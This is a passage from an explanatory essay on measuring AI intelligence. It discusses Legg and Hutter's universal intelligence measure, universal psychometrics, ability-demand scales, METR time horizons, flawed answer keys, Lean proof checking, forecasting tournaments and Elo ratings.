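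Markus Müller tried to avoid that decision by ranking the machines according to how easily they simulate one another. He based the probability that one universal machine would simulate another on the length of the interpreter, then looked for a set of probabilities over all machines that would stay the same as this process continued. He proved that there isn't one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer to Hutter's request for natural machines. It concludes that a class of machines that is good for prediction can't allow arbitrary weights, but it doesn't identify such a class.

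Another proposal is to agree on a common reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues, about prediction, that the choice of machine matters little if everyone uses the same one. Agreement would make intelligence scores comparable, but the ranking of agents would still depend on the machine chosen. Switching from metres to feet never changes which of two planks is longer, whereas switching reference machines can change which of two agents scores as more intelligent.

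There is some evidence that ordinary choices of reference machine are harmless. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness turned the definition into a working test, using a very simple programming language as the reference machine. This was the first machine they tried, and it gave sensible results that stayed qualitatively the same after minor changes to the language. They counted this as one data point and called for tests on other machines. Small variants of one language are also likely to share its bias.

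Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that a good machine should be symmetric. They allow negative rewards and pair each environment with a mirror image that punishes whatever the original rewards. On a symmetric machine, the two always have the same complexity, so an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero, because whatever it earns by luck in one environment it loses in the mirror image. This removes one kind of unfairness, but countless machines still qualify, because any universal machine can be modified to have the symmetry while keeping its other biases, such as favouring chess.

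Alexander and Hutter also defend the measure's dependence on the machine, saying it might be useful because there are many kinds of intelligence. A tester could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs, and could measure other kinds on other machines. This fits the pluralist view that there are many capacities and no single ranking, but it gives up the claim that the measure is universal. It also leaves someone to decide which machines measure intelligence at all, because Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that on some machine doing nothing is nearly the best policy, and few people would call that another kind of intelligence.

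### Complexity, reward and the agent's own computing

Even after choosing a machine, nobody can calculate *K* in general. Finding the shortest program for something requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Estimates of *K* can only come down, because a shorter program may always turn up. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition needn't be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities of any kind, although no one can check for all of them. If they defined it as a sequence that passes the usual checks, somebody could design a regular sequence that passed. Practical tests have to replace *K* with something computable, such as a measure that also counts a program's running time.

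Alexander objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. An agent that made great scientific discoveries but missed some very simple patterns could score lower than one that did the opposite. The figure of 100 depends on the machine, because on the one where all agents are equal, no program is that short. But on any machine, each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a single complex task such as chess counts for very little. Legg and Hutter see this as an advantage when they place Deep Blue below a simple learner. It is less attractive for comparing systems that have all mastered the simple environments, because their remaining differences barely affect the score.

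Alexander's alternative replaces the weighted sum with an election. Each environment votes for whichever agent earns more in it, and a mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which groups of environments are large enough to win. With a finite number of voters, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that any fair method of this type lets a single voter decide everything. With infinitely many voters, there are fair methods in which no finite group of environments can decide the result, so the simplest hundred or million no longer determine the winner. But mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down an example of the required ultrafilter. Different ultrafilters can also give different winners, so the choice of ultrafilter replaces the choice of weights.

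Another objection is that the measure expresses everything as reward. Alexander replies that a reward can stand for many things, such as gold from a mine or good ratings on a website, and that designers can build environments that encourage translation or protein analysis. To do well in all of them, an agent would need creativity and the ability to learn, or at least to behave as if it had them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of goals, in which an agent values whole histories instead of adding up rewards.

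These replies work better for tasks than for agents. A chatbot normally gets no reward while it answers a question, so a tester would have to put the rewards into the conversation and hope that it tried to earn them. If it scored low, it might be unable to do the tasks or indifferent to the rewards, just as a monkey may fail a test because it doesn't want the food. Alexander and Hutter consider an extreme case, an agent that skilfully seeks punishment. Its score is negative, but getting that score takes skill, just as getting every question wrong on a true-or-false test requires knowing the answers. They suggest that the absolute value of the score is an equally valid measure, which captures the ability to reach extremes of reward in either direction.

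*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the measure also leaves out how much computing an agent does. A huge table listing the right action for every situation would score as highly as a clever program. Leike and Hutter proved that a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in such a table. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they care only how well an agent performs, not how it works. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. That is a fair point about the meaning of "intelligence", but anyone paying for the computing will also want to know how much it costs.

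### What is left for people to choose

A test can depend on people for its tasks, scale, answers or judges. Legg and Hutter remove people from all four. The tasks are all the computable environments, the scale is a sum of rewards, and no one has to supply answers or judge results. Intelligence can therefore be defined without a human reference, but the definition requires a choice of weights for the environments and doesn't supply it.

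A choice made by people doesn't necessarily use people as the reference. For example, someone who picks a reference machine because it has few parts isn't comparing anything with people. The preference for simplicity is harder to separate from people, because Legg and Hutter justify it partly by noting that human intelligence tests reward it, though scientists rely on it too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

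Human standards return more directly when the aim is to measure something useful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the measure as a formal basis for its discussion and describes that use as "not literal". It defines artificial general intelligence by the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. It also acknowledges the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant one for systems that have to work in ours. One remedy it mentions is to give more weight to tasks of present or future human interest. A softer version is to change the reference machine, and the paper accepts that this choice may matter in practice.

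In *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), José Hernández-Orallo, who has worked on formal tests of intelligence since the 1990s, deliberately uses language models as reference machines, with prompts in ordinary language as their programs. On a traditional minimal machine, a list of the English monarchs has no short description, because the program has to spell out the names. A language model needs only the prompt "the kings and queens of England". The list is simple only for a machine that has been trained on human writing.

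## Tests that any system could take

Legg and Hutter's definition covers every system, but nobody can run a test made of infinitely many environments. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, have tried to build practical tests that also apply to any system. They call the field universal psychometrics, after psychometrics, the measurement of people's mental abilities. Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda (2012), in *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals*, call the field's subjects the "machine kingdom". It includes any individual or collective, whether artificial, biological or hybrid, such as a crow, a chess engine, an ant colony or a person with an internet connection.

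### The same task through different interfaces

Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, which paralyses the body but leaves the mind intact. People took her to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, use cases like hers to separate a task from its interface, meaning the signals that present the task and carry back the answers. A universal test keeps the task exactly the same and fits the interface to each subject. Suppose the task is to learn where rewards will appear next in a repeating pattern. The interfaces might look like this:

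| | Person | Rat | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Coloured squares on a screen | Lights and smells | A string of characters |
| Actions | Mouse clicks | Walking to a place | Printing a character |
| Speed | A few seconds a step | As long as the walk takes | Millionths of a second |
| Rewards | Points | Food | Numbers |
| Instructions | A few sentences | None, only practice | The format of the input |

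An interface is fair if it neither adds information about the task nor hides any. That leaves many possibilities. A person could get the pattern as a string of characters too, but most people would do much better with the squares. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore want testers to try many settings and keep the best result:

*U*(*π*) = max over *θ* of *Υ*(*π*, *θ*)

Here *π* is the subject, *θ* is a setting of the timing and the level of detail, and *Υ* is the subject's score on the tasks at that setting. Timing includes how long the information stays visible and how long the subject has to respond. A chimpanzee called Ayumu could note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, which is too short for many people to locate even one.

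Testers cannot try every setting, so the best score they find may be too low, as it was for the elephants that would not reach for fruit with sticks. It may also be too high, because a long search for the right setting gives the subject practice, which might teach it the ability they meant to measure. Testers can avoid this with a program by restarting it before each attempt.

The method also assumes that testers know what the subject wants. In the hardest case Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider, testers do not know the subject's goals, how to communicate with it, or even which things around them are subjects, as in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They call a test that could cover every natural and artificial agent in a reasonable time "just a theoretical idea". They are more hopeful about tests in restricted settings such as computer games and social networks.

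### Difficulty without test-takers

Exam setters usually find out how hard a question is by giving it to people and counting the correct answers. A test for any system can't rely on this, because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a program. Hernández-Orallo's sequence test, the C-test, which dates from around 2000, instead computes the difficulty of a series of letters from the programs that can print it:

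*Kt*(*x*) = min over *p* of [length of *p* + log₂(running time of *p*)]

where *p* is any program that prints the series *x*, and its length is in bits. Suppose a 20-bit program prints a series in 1,024 steps. Its total is 20 + 10 = 30. A 12-bit program that takes about a million steps has a total of 32, so the longer, faster program determines the difficulty.

Counting the running time also makes the difficulty computable, which Kolmogorov complexity is not. Once a search has found a program whose length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 30, it can abandon any 12-bit program after 2¹⁸ steps, since that program's total would then exceed 30. The difficulty still depends on the programming language.

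The series resemble those in IQ tests. A series like a, d, g, j needs only a rule for skipping two letters, while one that alternates between two such rules needs a longer program. A subject's score is the sum of its performance at increasing levels of difficulty. The format comes from human tests, although people do not set the difficulties or supply the answers.

These difficulties need not match what people find hard. A short, fast program can multiply two twenty-digit numbers, but few people can do it in their heads. Recognising a friend's face takes a much longer program, but people do it almost effortlessly. This mismatch is a problem only if the measure is used to predict how people will do.

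The C-test's format is a bigger weakness. All its questions are of one kind, so a program can specialise in them, however carefully their difficulty is calculated. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues infer in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011) that such programs could also do well on the C-test.

### The anytime test

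To widen the range of tasks, *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández Orallo and Dowe, 2010) replaced the series with environments in which a subject acts and receives rewards. They called this an anytime test because testers can stop it at any time, and the result becomes more accurate the longer it runs.

The test begins with very simple environments and a very fast pace. If the subject does well, the environments become more complex, and if it does badly, the pace slows. The test starts fast because testers may not know the subject's natural speed, and a test that started slowly enough for a plant could take years to become fast enough for a program. The score reflects how complex and fast the environments became before the subject could no longer cope. Legg and Hutter's measure instead averages over all environments.

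The environments must also meet two conditions. A subject that acts at random must get zero reward on average, and no action may trap a subject in a situation where its rewards are always good or always bad. The second condition excludes the hell environments in Leike and Hutter's proofs, but it also means the test can't measure the important ability to avoid irreversible mistakes.

### Twenty people and a learning program

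Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version of this test, without the adaptation, to 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, and to a standard program called Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. It corrects the table using a prediction error much like the one dopamine neurons appear to signal.

Each exercise took place in a world of three to nine cells, with random connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in a repeating pattern. Good left rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left penalties, but the subject did not know in advance which character was which. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given them a hint. Q-learning received a description of what was in the cells. Each subject did seven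 exercises with 350 steps in total, which the researchers expected to take a person about 20 minutes.

Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a subject moving at random would have averaged 0. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about half the time.

The researchers estimated the complexity of each exercise by compressing the pattern that Good and Evil followed and measuring the length of the result. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. Difficulty computed without any test-takers therefore predicted rewards, but it accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation for people and 20 per cent for the program.

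Parts of the set-up favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning beforehand and kept the best. But they did not think this explained why a program they considered "not very intelligent" had matched their colleagues, and they mainly blamed the choice of environments. Giving simple environments more weight produced mostly simple patterns, and Good and Evil repeated their patterns whatever the subject did. The test hardly rewarded building on earlier knowledge or understanding others. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that a test might work for people and for machines separately but still fail to put them on one scale.

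A computer generated the tasks and marked the results without any human reference. The researchers then used one to judge the test, rejecting its result on the grounds that people are obviously more intelligent than Q-learning. Legg and Hutter had warned against this kind of reasoning. A better reason to reject the result is that the score is nearly useless for predicting what the subjects can do elsewhere. Unlike Q-learning, the people could also hold a conversation or learn a card game from its written rules. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later wrote that the experiment showed only that the test did not measure intelligence properly, not that it wasn't universal.

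### Predicting practical performance

Whether a test's scores predict performance outside the test can be checked for any kind of system. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, did this for language models. They compared scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles based on Chollet's ideas about intelligence, with scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They also examined results on question answering, extracting information from text and programming. Models that scored higher on the puzzles were not reliably preferred by people or better at the practical tasks.

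The comparison with votes is weak evidence against the puzzles, because voters may prefer an answer for its style. The practical tasks are more of a problem for the claim that the puzzles measure a general capacity, but less of one for the narrower claim that the puzzles measure how well a model handles unfamiliar puzzles.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define it as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, *Q*, without assuming that a single capacity lies behind it. To defend this, they imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. The last tries to give his robot a general "athletic intelligence", but no version of it suits all three sports. The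 example is circular because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports make incompatible demands. If good balance helped in all three, the last engineer might do well.

An average can also conceal a lot. A model that fails only the easiest tasks may have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot the success rate *ψ* against difficulty *h*, and define a second measure of generality from the spread of the successes:

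*Γ* = 1/*S*, where *S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

and *h̄* is the average difficulty, weighted by success. Suppose that one model always succeeds up to difficulty 4 and never beyond it, while another succeeds half the time up to difficulty 8. Their overall success is equal, but *Γ* is 0.43 for the consistent model and 0.22 for the erratic one. So far this is reasonable. But a model that always succeeds up to difficulty 8 gets only 0.15, although it does at least as well as both of the others at every difficulty. *Γ* is therefore useful only for comparing models whose overall success is about the same.

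This definition of generality does not require a machine to resemble or match people. But people still have to choose *Q*, and if they choose tasks that users care about, that choice depends on a human reference. The choice of *Q* can also reverse a ranking, just as the choice of reference machine can in Legg and Hutter's measure.

### Rating tasks by their demands

A test can predict more if it records why each question is hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate questions on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and its volume, which depends on how long it takes to answer.

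Each demand has levels from 0 to 5 or more, with written descriptions and examples. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Answering might require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these levels. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five members of the research team.

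Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability in one area using the questions that make no higher demand in any other area. They plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, and its ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly, but this figure depends on the mix of questions. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would reduce the percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. The calculation uses only that model's answers, so adding other models or human test-takers would not change the result.

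A model's abilities can then be compared with a question's demands. If a model's abilities in four areas are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability in the second area is too low. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a small program on each model's past results. The standard measure of the program's accuracy is how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. In figures from the ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, the programs average about 0.82 across 15 models for new questions from familiar tasks, and 0.80 for tasks left out of the training.

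The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is good evidence that the scales measure something that carries over between tasks. But the questions were all in text and had answers that a program could check, and more capable models have since appeared. It is unclear whether the same method could predict the outcome of a month-long project.

Researchers can also use the ratings to check benchmarks. The ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks said their tests measured with what the questions demanded. By the team's criteria, the two did not overlap for nine of the benchmarks.

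### Where people remain in the scales

Zhou and colleagues anchored the levels to people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) could answer a question at level *l*, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. They noticed this pattern in education statistics, where fewer people reach each higher stage, and extended it to all the scales. The volume scale uses the time a competent person would need. In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version, they trace the list of abilities to research on people, animals and machines. They acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture, partly because its makers want people to understand it.

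The human anchor doesn't affect which of two models is better on a single scale, because stretching a scale leaves the order of the models unchanged. It matters for comparing different scales, because without some common reference, "equally good at both" has no clear meaning. Suppose everyone reaches level 1 in both knowledge and reasoning, and a model reaches level 4 in both. If each higher level is ten times rarer among people for knowledge but only three times rarer for reasoning, one person in 1,000 reaches the model's level in knowledge and one in 27 reaches it in reasoning.

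Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to replace the rule of thumb with data. They define the level of a question as

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that could answer it and *B* is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. They estimate *B* separately for each scale from people's results on tests such as PISA, an international survey of school pupils. Because the people who take such tests are not typical of humanity, they ask a language model to estimate how the whole world would have done. After this adjustment, current AI models are further ahead in knowledge, compared with people, than in other abilities.

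Nobody has tested the whole world, so the human reference in the adjusted scales comes partly from a machine. Romero and colleagues could check the machine's estimates only on smaller populations, for example by predicting the results of a full sample from those of one subgroup. They say that people should remain a reference, and they aim to make the comparison less arbitrary. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* similarly calls the capability of 2.54 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has on another scale "not really meaningful on its own" and adds human results to interpret it.

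### Prediction, benefit and the limits of the tester

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Someone who correctly forecasts rain but leaves their umbrella at home shows only the first ability.

Chen compares this definition with six others, including IQ scores, reward and learning efficiency, using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Under these criteria, a good replacement for a vague everyday concept should be similar to it, exact, useful to science and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple but have nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Some loss of similarity is acceptable, as when zoologists gave up a concept of fish that included whales because a narrower one was more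 useful.

Chen's definition refers to people only in its similarity criterion, because Chen wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing in a comparison of two AI systems as in a comparison of two people. This restricts what the word can mean without making people the scale, since the definition uses no human tasks or scores. The idea of benefit is harder to apply to machines. A crow that predicts where food will be gets to eat it, but when a chatbot predicts the weather, the user benefits. To test the chatbot, someone would have to decide what counts as a benefit for it, and rewards raise the same difficulty in Legg and Hutter's measure.

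*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as success across increasingly complex ranges of sensory input. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, an article arguing against human benchmarks, describes a similar idea, consistently solving many kinds of complex problem, as "uniformity of empirical success". The first definition gives only a partial order. It contains no human reference, but its framework also covers the evaluator, who has to infer a system's general ability from a limited sample of its behaviour. This inference is reliable only if the evaluator and the system are similar enough in what they sense and how they interpret it. As they diverge, the evaluation becomes less accurate and eventually impossible.

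If this is right, people could not reliably measure the general intelligence of a sufficiently alien mind, even with a test that it could take. Animal testing gives this claim some support, because researchers underestimated elephants partly by overlooking how they use their trunks. But people can check many achievements without resembling whatever produced them. A proof-checking program can confirm a proof regardless of how its author thinks, and everyone could see that Deep Blue had won at chess. The limit therefore applies to predicting what a system could do in untried situations. Zhou and colleagues predicted models' results on unfamiliar tasks, although the models work very differently from people. This is only weak evidence against the limit, because the models had learned from human writing and people had designed the benchmarks.

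## Measuring ability beyond the human range

Zhou and colleagues used only questions whose answers were already known. Most tests do the same, because a marker has to know more about the questions than the candidates do. But AI systems now solve problems that nobody had solved, and on some others they make fewer mistakes than the experts who supplied the answers.

### Wrong answer keys

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, on subjects from black holes to the flow of fluid over a plate. They asked for problems with answers that were easy to check but hard to guess. Contributors often adapted a calculation they had recently published. One problem was to redo a five-dimensional black-hole calculation in four dimensions, which took an author of the original paper about a day. Chandra and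 colleagues estimate that few other people could have solved it before modern AI, and that those few would have needed several days.

They gave the problems to AI agents, language models that could search the web and run their own code. They asked for numbers rather than formulas, because the same formula can be written in many equivalent ways. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Without web search it got 46.

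Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They took these cases back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions showed that Astra had been right in every case.

A faulty answer key can rank systems in the wrong order. If 5 of the 50 answers in a key are wrong, a system that solves every problem scores 90 per cent, while a system that makes the same five mistakes as the setters and solves the rest scores 100. Such faults are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them. Errors in the benchmarks, such as wrong solutions and ambiguous questions, accounted for 63 per cent of the error cases they examined.

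Correcting an answer key only where the model disagrees with it introduces a bias, because the corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check the answer. They are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but both might rely on a faulty formula in the same paper, since Astra's results without web search suggest that it has memorised much of the literature.

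### Scales that run out

A test score needs a scale even if the answer key is perfect. Romero and colleagues set a question's level by the share of the world's people who could answer it. If a tenth as many people can answer questions at each successive level, a question that only one person in eight billion can answer is at level 9.9. A question that nobody can answer has no level, because the level is calculated from the logarithm of the share of people who can answer, and zero has no logarithm.

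Percentage scores also have an upper limit. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A far better model could gain at most two percentage points on the first and none on the second.

A widely shared measure of AI agents uses human time as its unit. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve that one can write as

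*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time people need, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. With *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

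To use this scale, testers need people who can finish the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculates the horizons with this uncertainty included. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

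Testers also need tasks that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, and according to Understanding AI, a newsletter, METR could only place the model's time horizon between 5 and 66 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The same proportional increase in task length does not add the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

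Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Such estimates can extend the scale for a while, but some tasks have no human completion time to estimate. Mathematicians failed for more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's model Claude then proved it with Levent Alpoge. The failed attempts show that the problem was very hard for people, but not how long a person would need to solve it. Computing difficulty from the task itself, as the C-test does, would avoid this problem, though the method suits letter series better than open mathematics.

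### Proofs that a computer can check

People or machines can write out a full proof in the language Lean, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the ones before. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. This is useful because Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems after its mathematics benchmarks were no longer hard enough. The papers fall into 372 families of related results. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the papers include Lean code.

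Lean checks a proof against the theorem as someone typed it in, which may not be the theorem in the paper. The post's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. If the person typing it forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0, the typed statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but no proof of it will pass.

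A person who knows Lean would spot that mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of definitions. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead.

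The paper and the code can also contain different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs. The theorem therefore still holds, but mathematicians who read the paper are not reading the proof that the computer checked.

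Lean checks the proof of one theorem at a time, and using its results to measure ability takes further choices. When OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Without that number, a success rate can't be calculated. OpenAI had picked problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, so it was treating human failure as a sign of difficulty. That is a rough guide, because a problem can also stay open when few people work on it.

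### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Many problems, like finding a proof, have answers that are easier to check than to find. Few people can say offhand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 2,021, but anyone can confirm that 43 × 47 does. No human needs to be able to solve such a problem, however hard it is, because the person setting it can start with the two factors and show only their product. Longer factors make the problem harder, so a system's score could be the length of the longest number it can factor in a given time.

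The one problem that Astra failed in TheoPhysEval works in a similar way. Its setter knew an equation and the curve it leads to. The agents had to find such an equation from the curve, and none of the five did. Chandra and colleagues do not treat this as a clear failure, because the solution depends partly on a play on terms in the question.

Solutions to some open problems can be checked just as easily. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, and checking it is often a routine calculation. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which a person with no formal expertise in mathematics prompted an agent that found a counterexample to a conjecture of Thakur's in number theory. But when a system finds no counterexample, the system may be too weak or the conjecture may be true.

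Success can also be misleading, because a system that factors very large numbers may only be running a published program on a large computer. METR (2026) notes, as a limitation of its time horizons, that developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade. Models therefore get intensive practice at these tasks, and their scores tend to overestimate how well they do on real work.

### Events in the world

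A forecasting test is fair even to a system that knows more than its examiners, because nobody knows the answers in advance and the examiners can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. One common rule gives a forecaster ln *p* points, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Scores are zero or below, and higher is better. On average, honest, accurate probabilities score best under this rule. For example, if an event has a 70 per cent chance on the best available information, a forecaster who says 70 per cent averages −0.611 on such events, one who says 60 per cent averages −0.632, and one who says 80 per cent averages −0.639.

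Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a tournament on events from January to May 2026, with questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The 173 bots, 62 of them run by Metaculus, forecast the answers to 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus compared them with the ten best bots. If it chose those bots partly by their results on the same questions, some of them made the top ten through luck.

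The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that leading AI systems are probably now as accurate as superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) on the institute's own test.

A tie between people and bots does not show how good either is. In the invented case, no forecaster can average better than −0.611, however intelligent, because the outcomes depend partly on chance. People and bots may both be close to that limit, or both far below it. A bot might also match good forecasters by copying a betting market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so forecasters can only be compared with one another.

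### Contests between systems

The bots still competed against one another on the 198 questions that the professionals did not answer. Metaculus needed only the outcomes to rank them, not human forecasts. Games such as chess work in the same way.

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the usual method of turning results into ratings. If system A has rating *a* and system B has rating *b*, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

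*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Testers who know the score can work backwards to the gap between the ratings:

*a* − *b* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*))

Suppose three chess programs play one another, with no human players. A scores 76 points in 100 games against B, which puts it 200 rating points ahead. B scores 64 in 100 against C, a gap of 100. A should then be 300 points ahead of C, and the rating formula predicts that it will score about 85 in 100 against C. Testers can check this by having A play C. If C won the match, the results would be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no set of ratings would fit them.

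The matches determine the differences between the programs' ratings, but not where the scale begins. If the testers give C a rating of 1,000, B gets 1,100 and A gets 1,300. If they give C a rating of 0, B gets 100 and A gets 300. Both sets of ratings predict the same score in every match, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Calling A 30 per cent better than C would therefore be meaningless.

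Testers could avoid a human reference by assigning zero to a program that moves at random. The numbers would then be definite, but no one could tell from them how A would do against a person. Astral Codex Ten's article suggests that forecasting scores get an absolute meaning only when they include groups whose ability we already have a sense of, such as members of the public.

Relative ratings can measure ability beyond the range that human solve rates cover. If A won all 100 games against C, the formula would make the gap infinite, just as a question that nobody answers correctly has no level. But the testers could add programs of intermediate strength, each of which sometimes loses to the next, and add up the gaps. They can always build another program, but they cannot find a person whose ability is between that of the best person alive and that of a far better machine.

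A game can still be too simple to separate the best players. Two perfect players at noughts and crosses always draw, so nobody can rate higher than they do. A chess rating also measures only chess, and somebody has to decide which games are worth playing.

### Work that nothing settles

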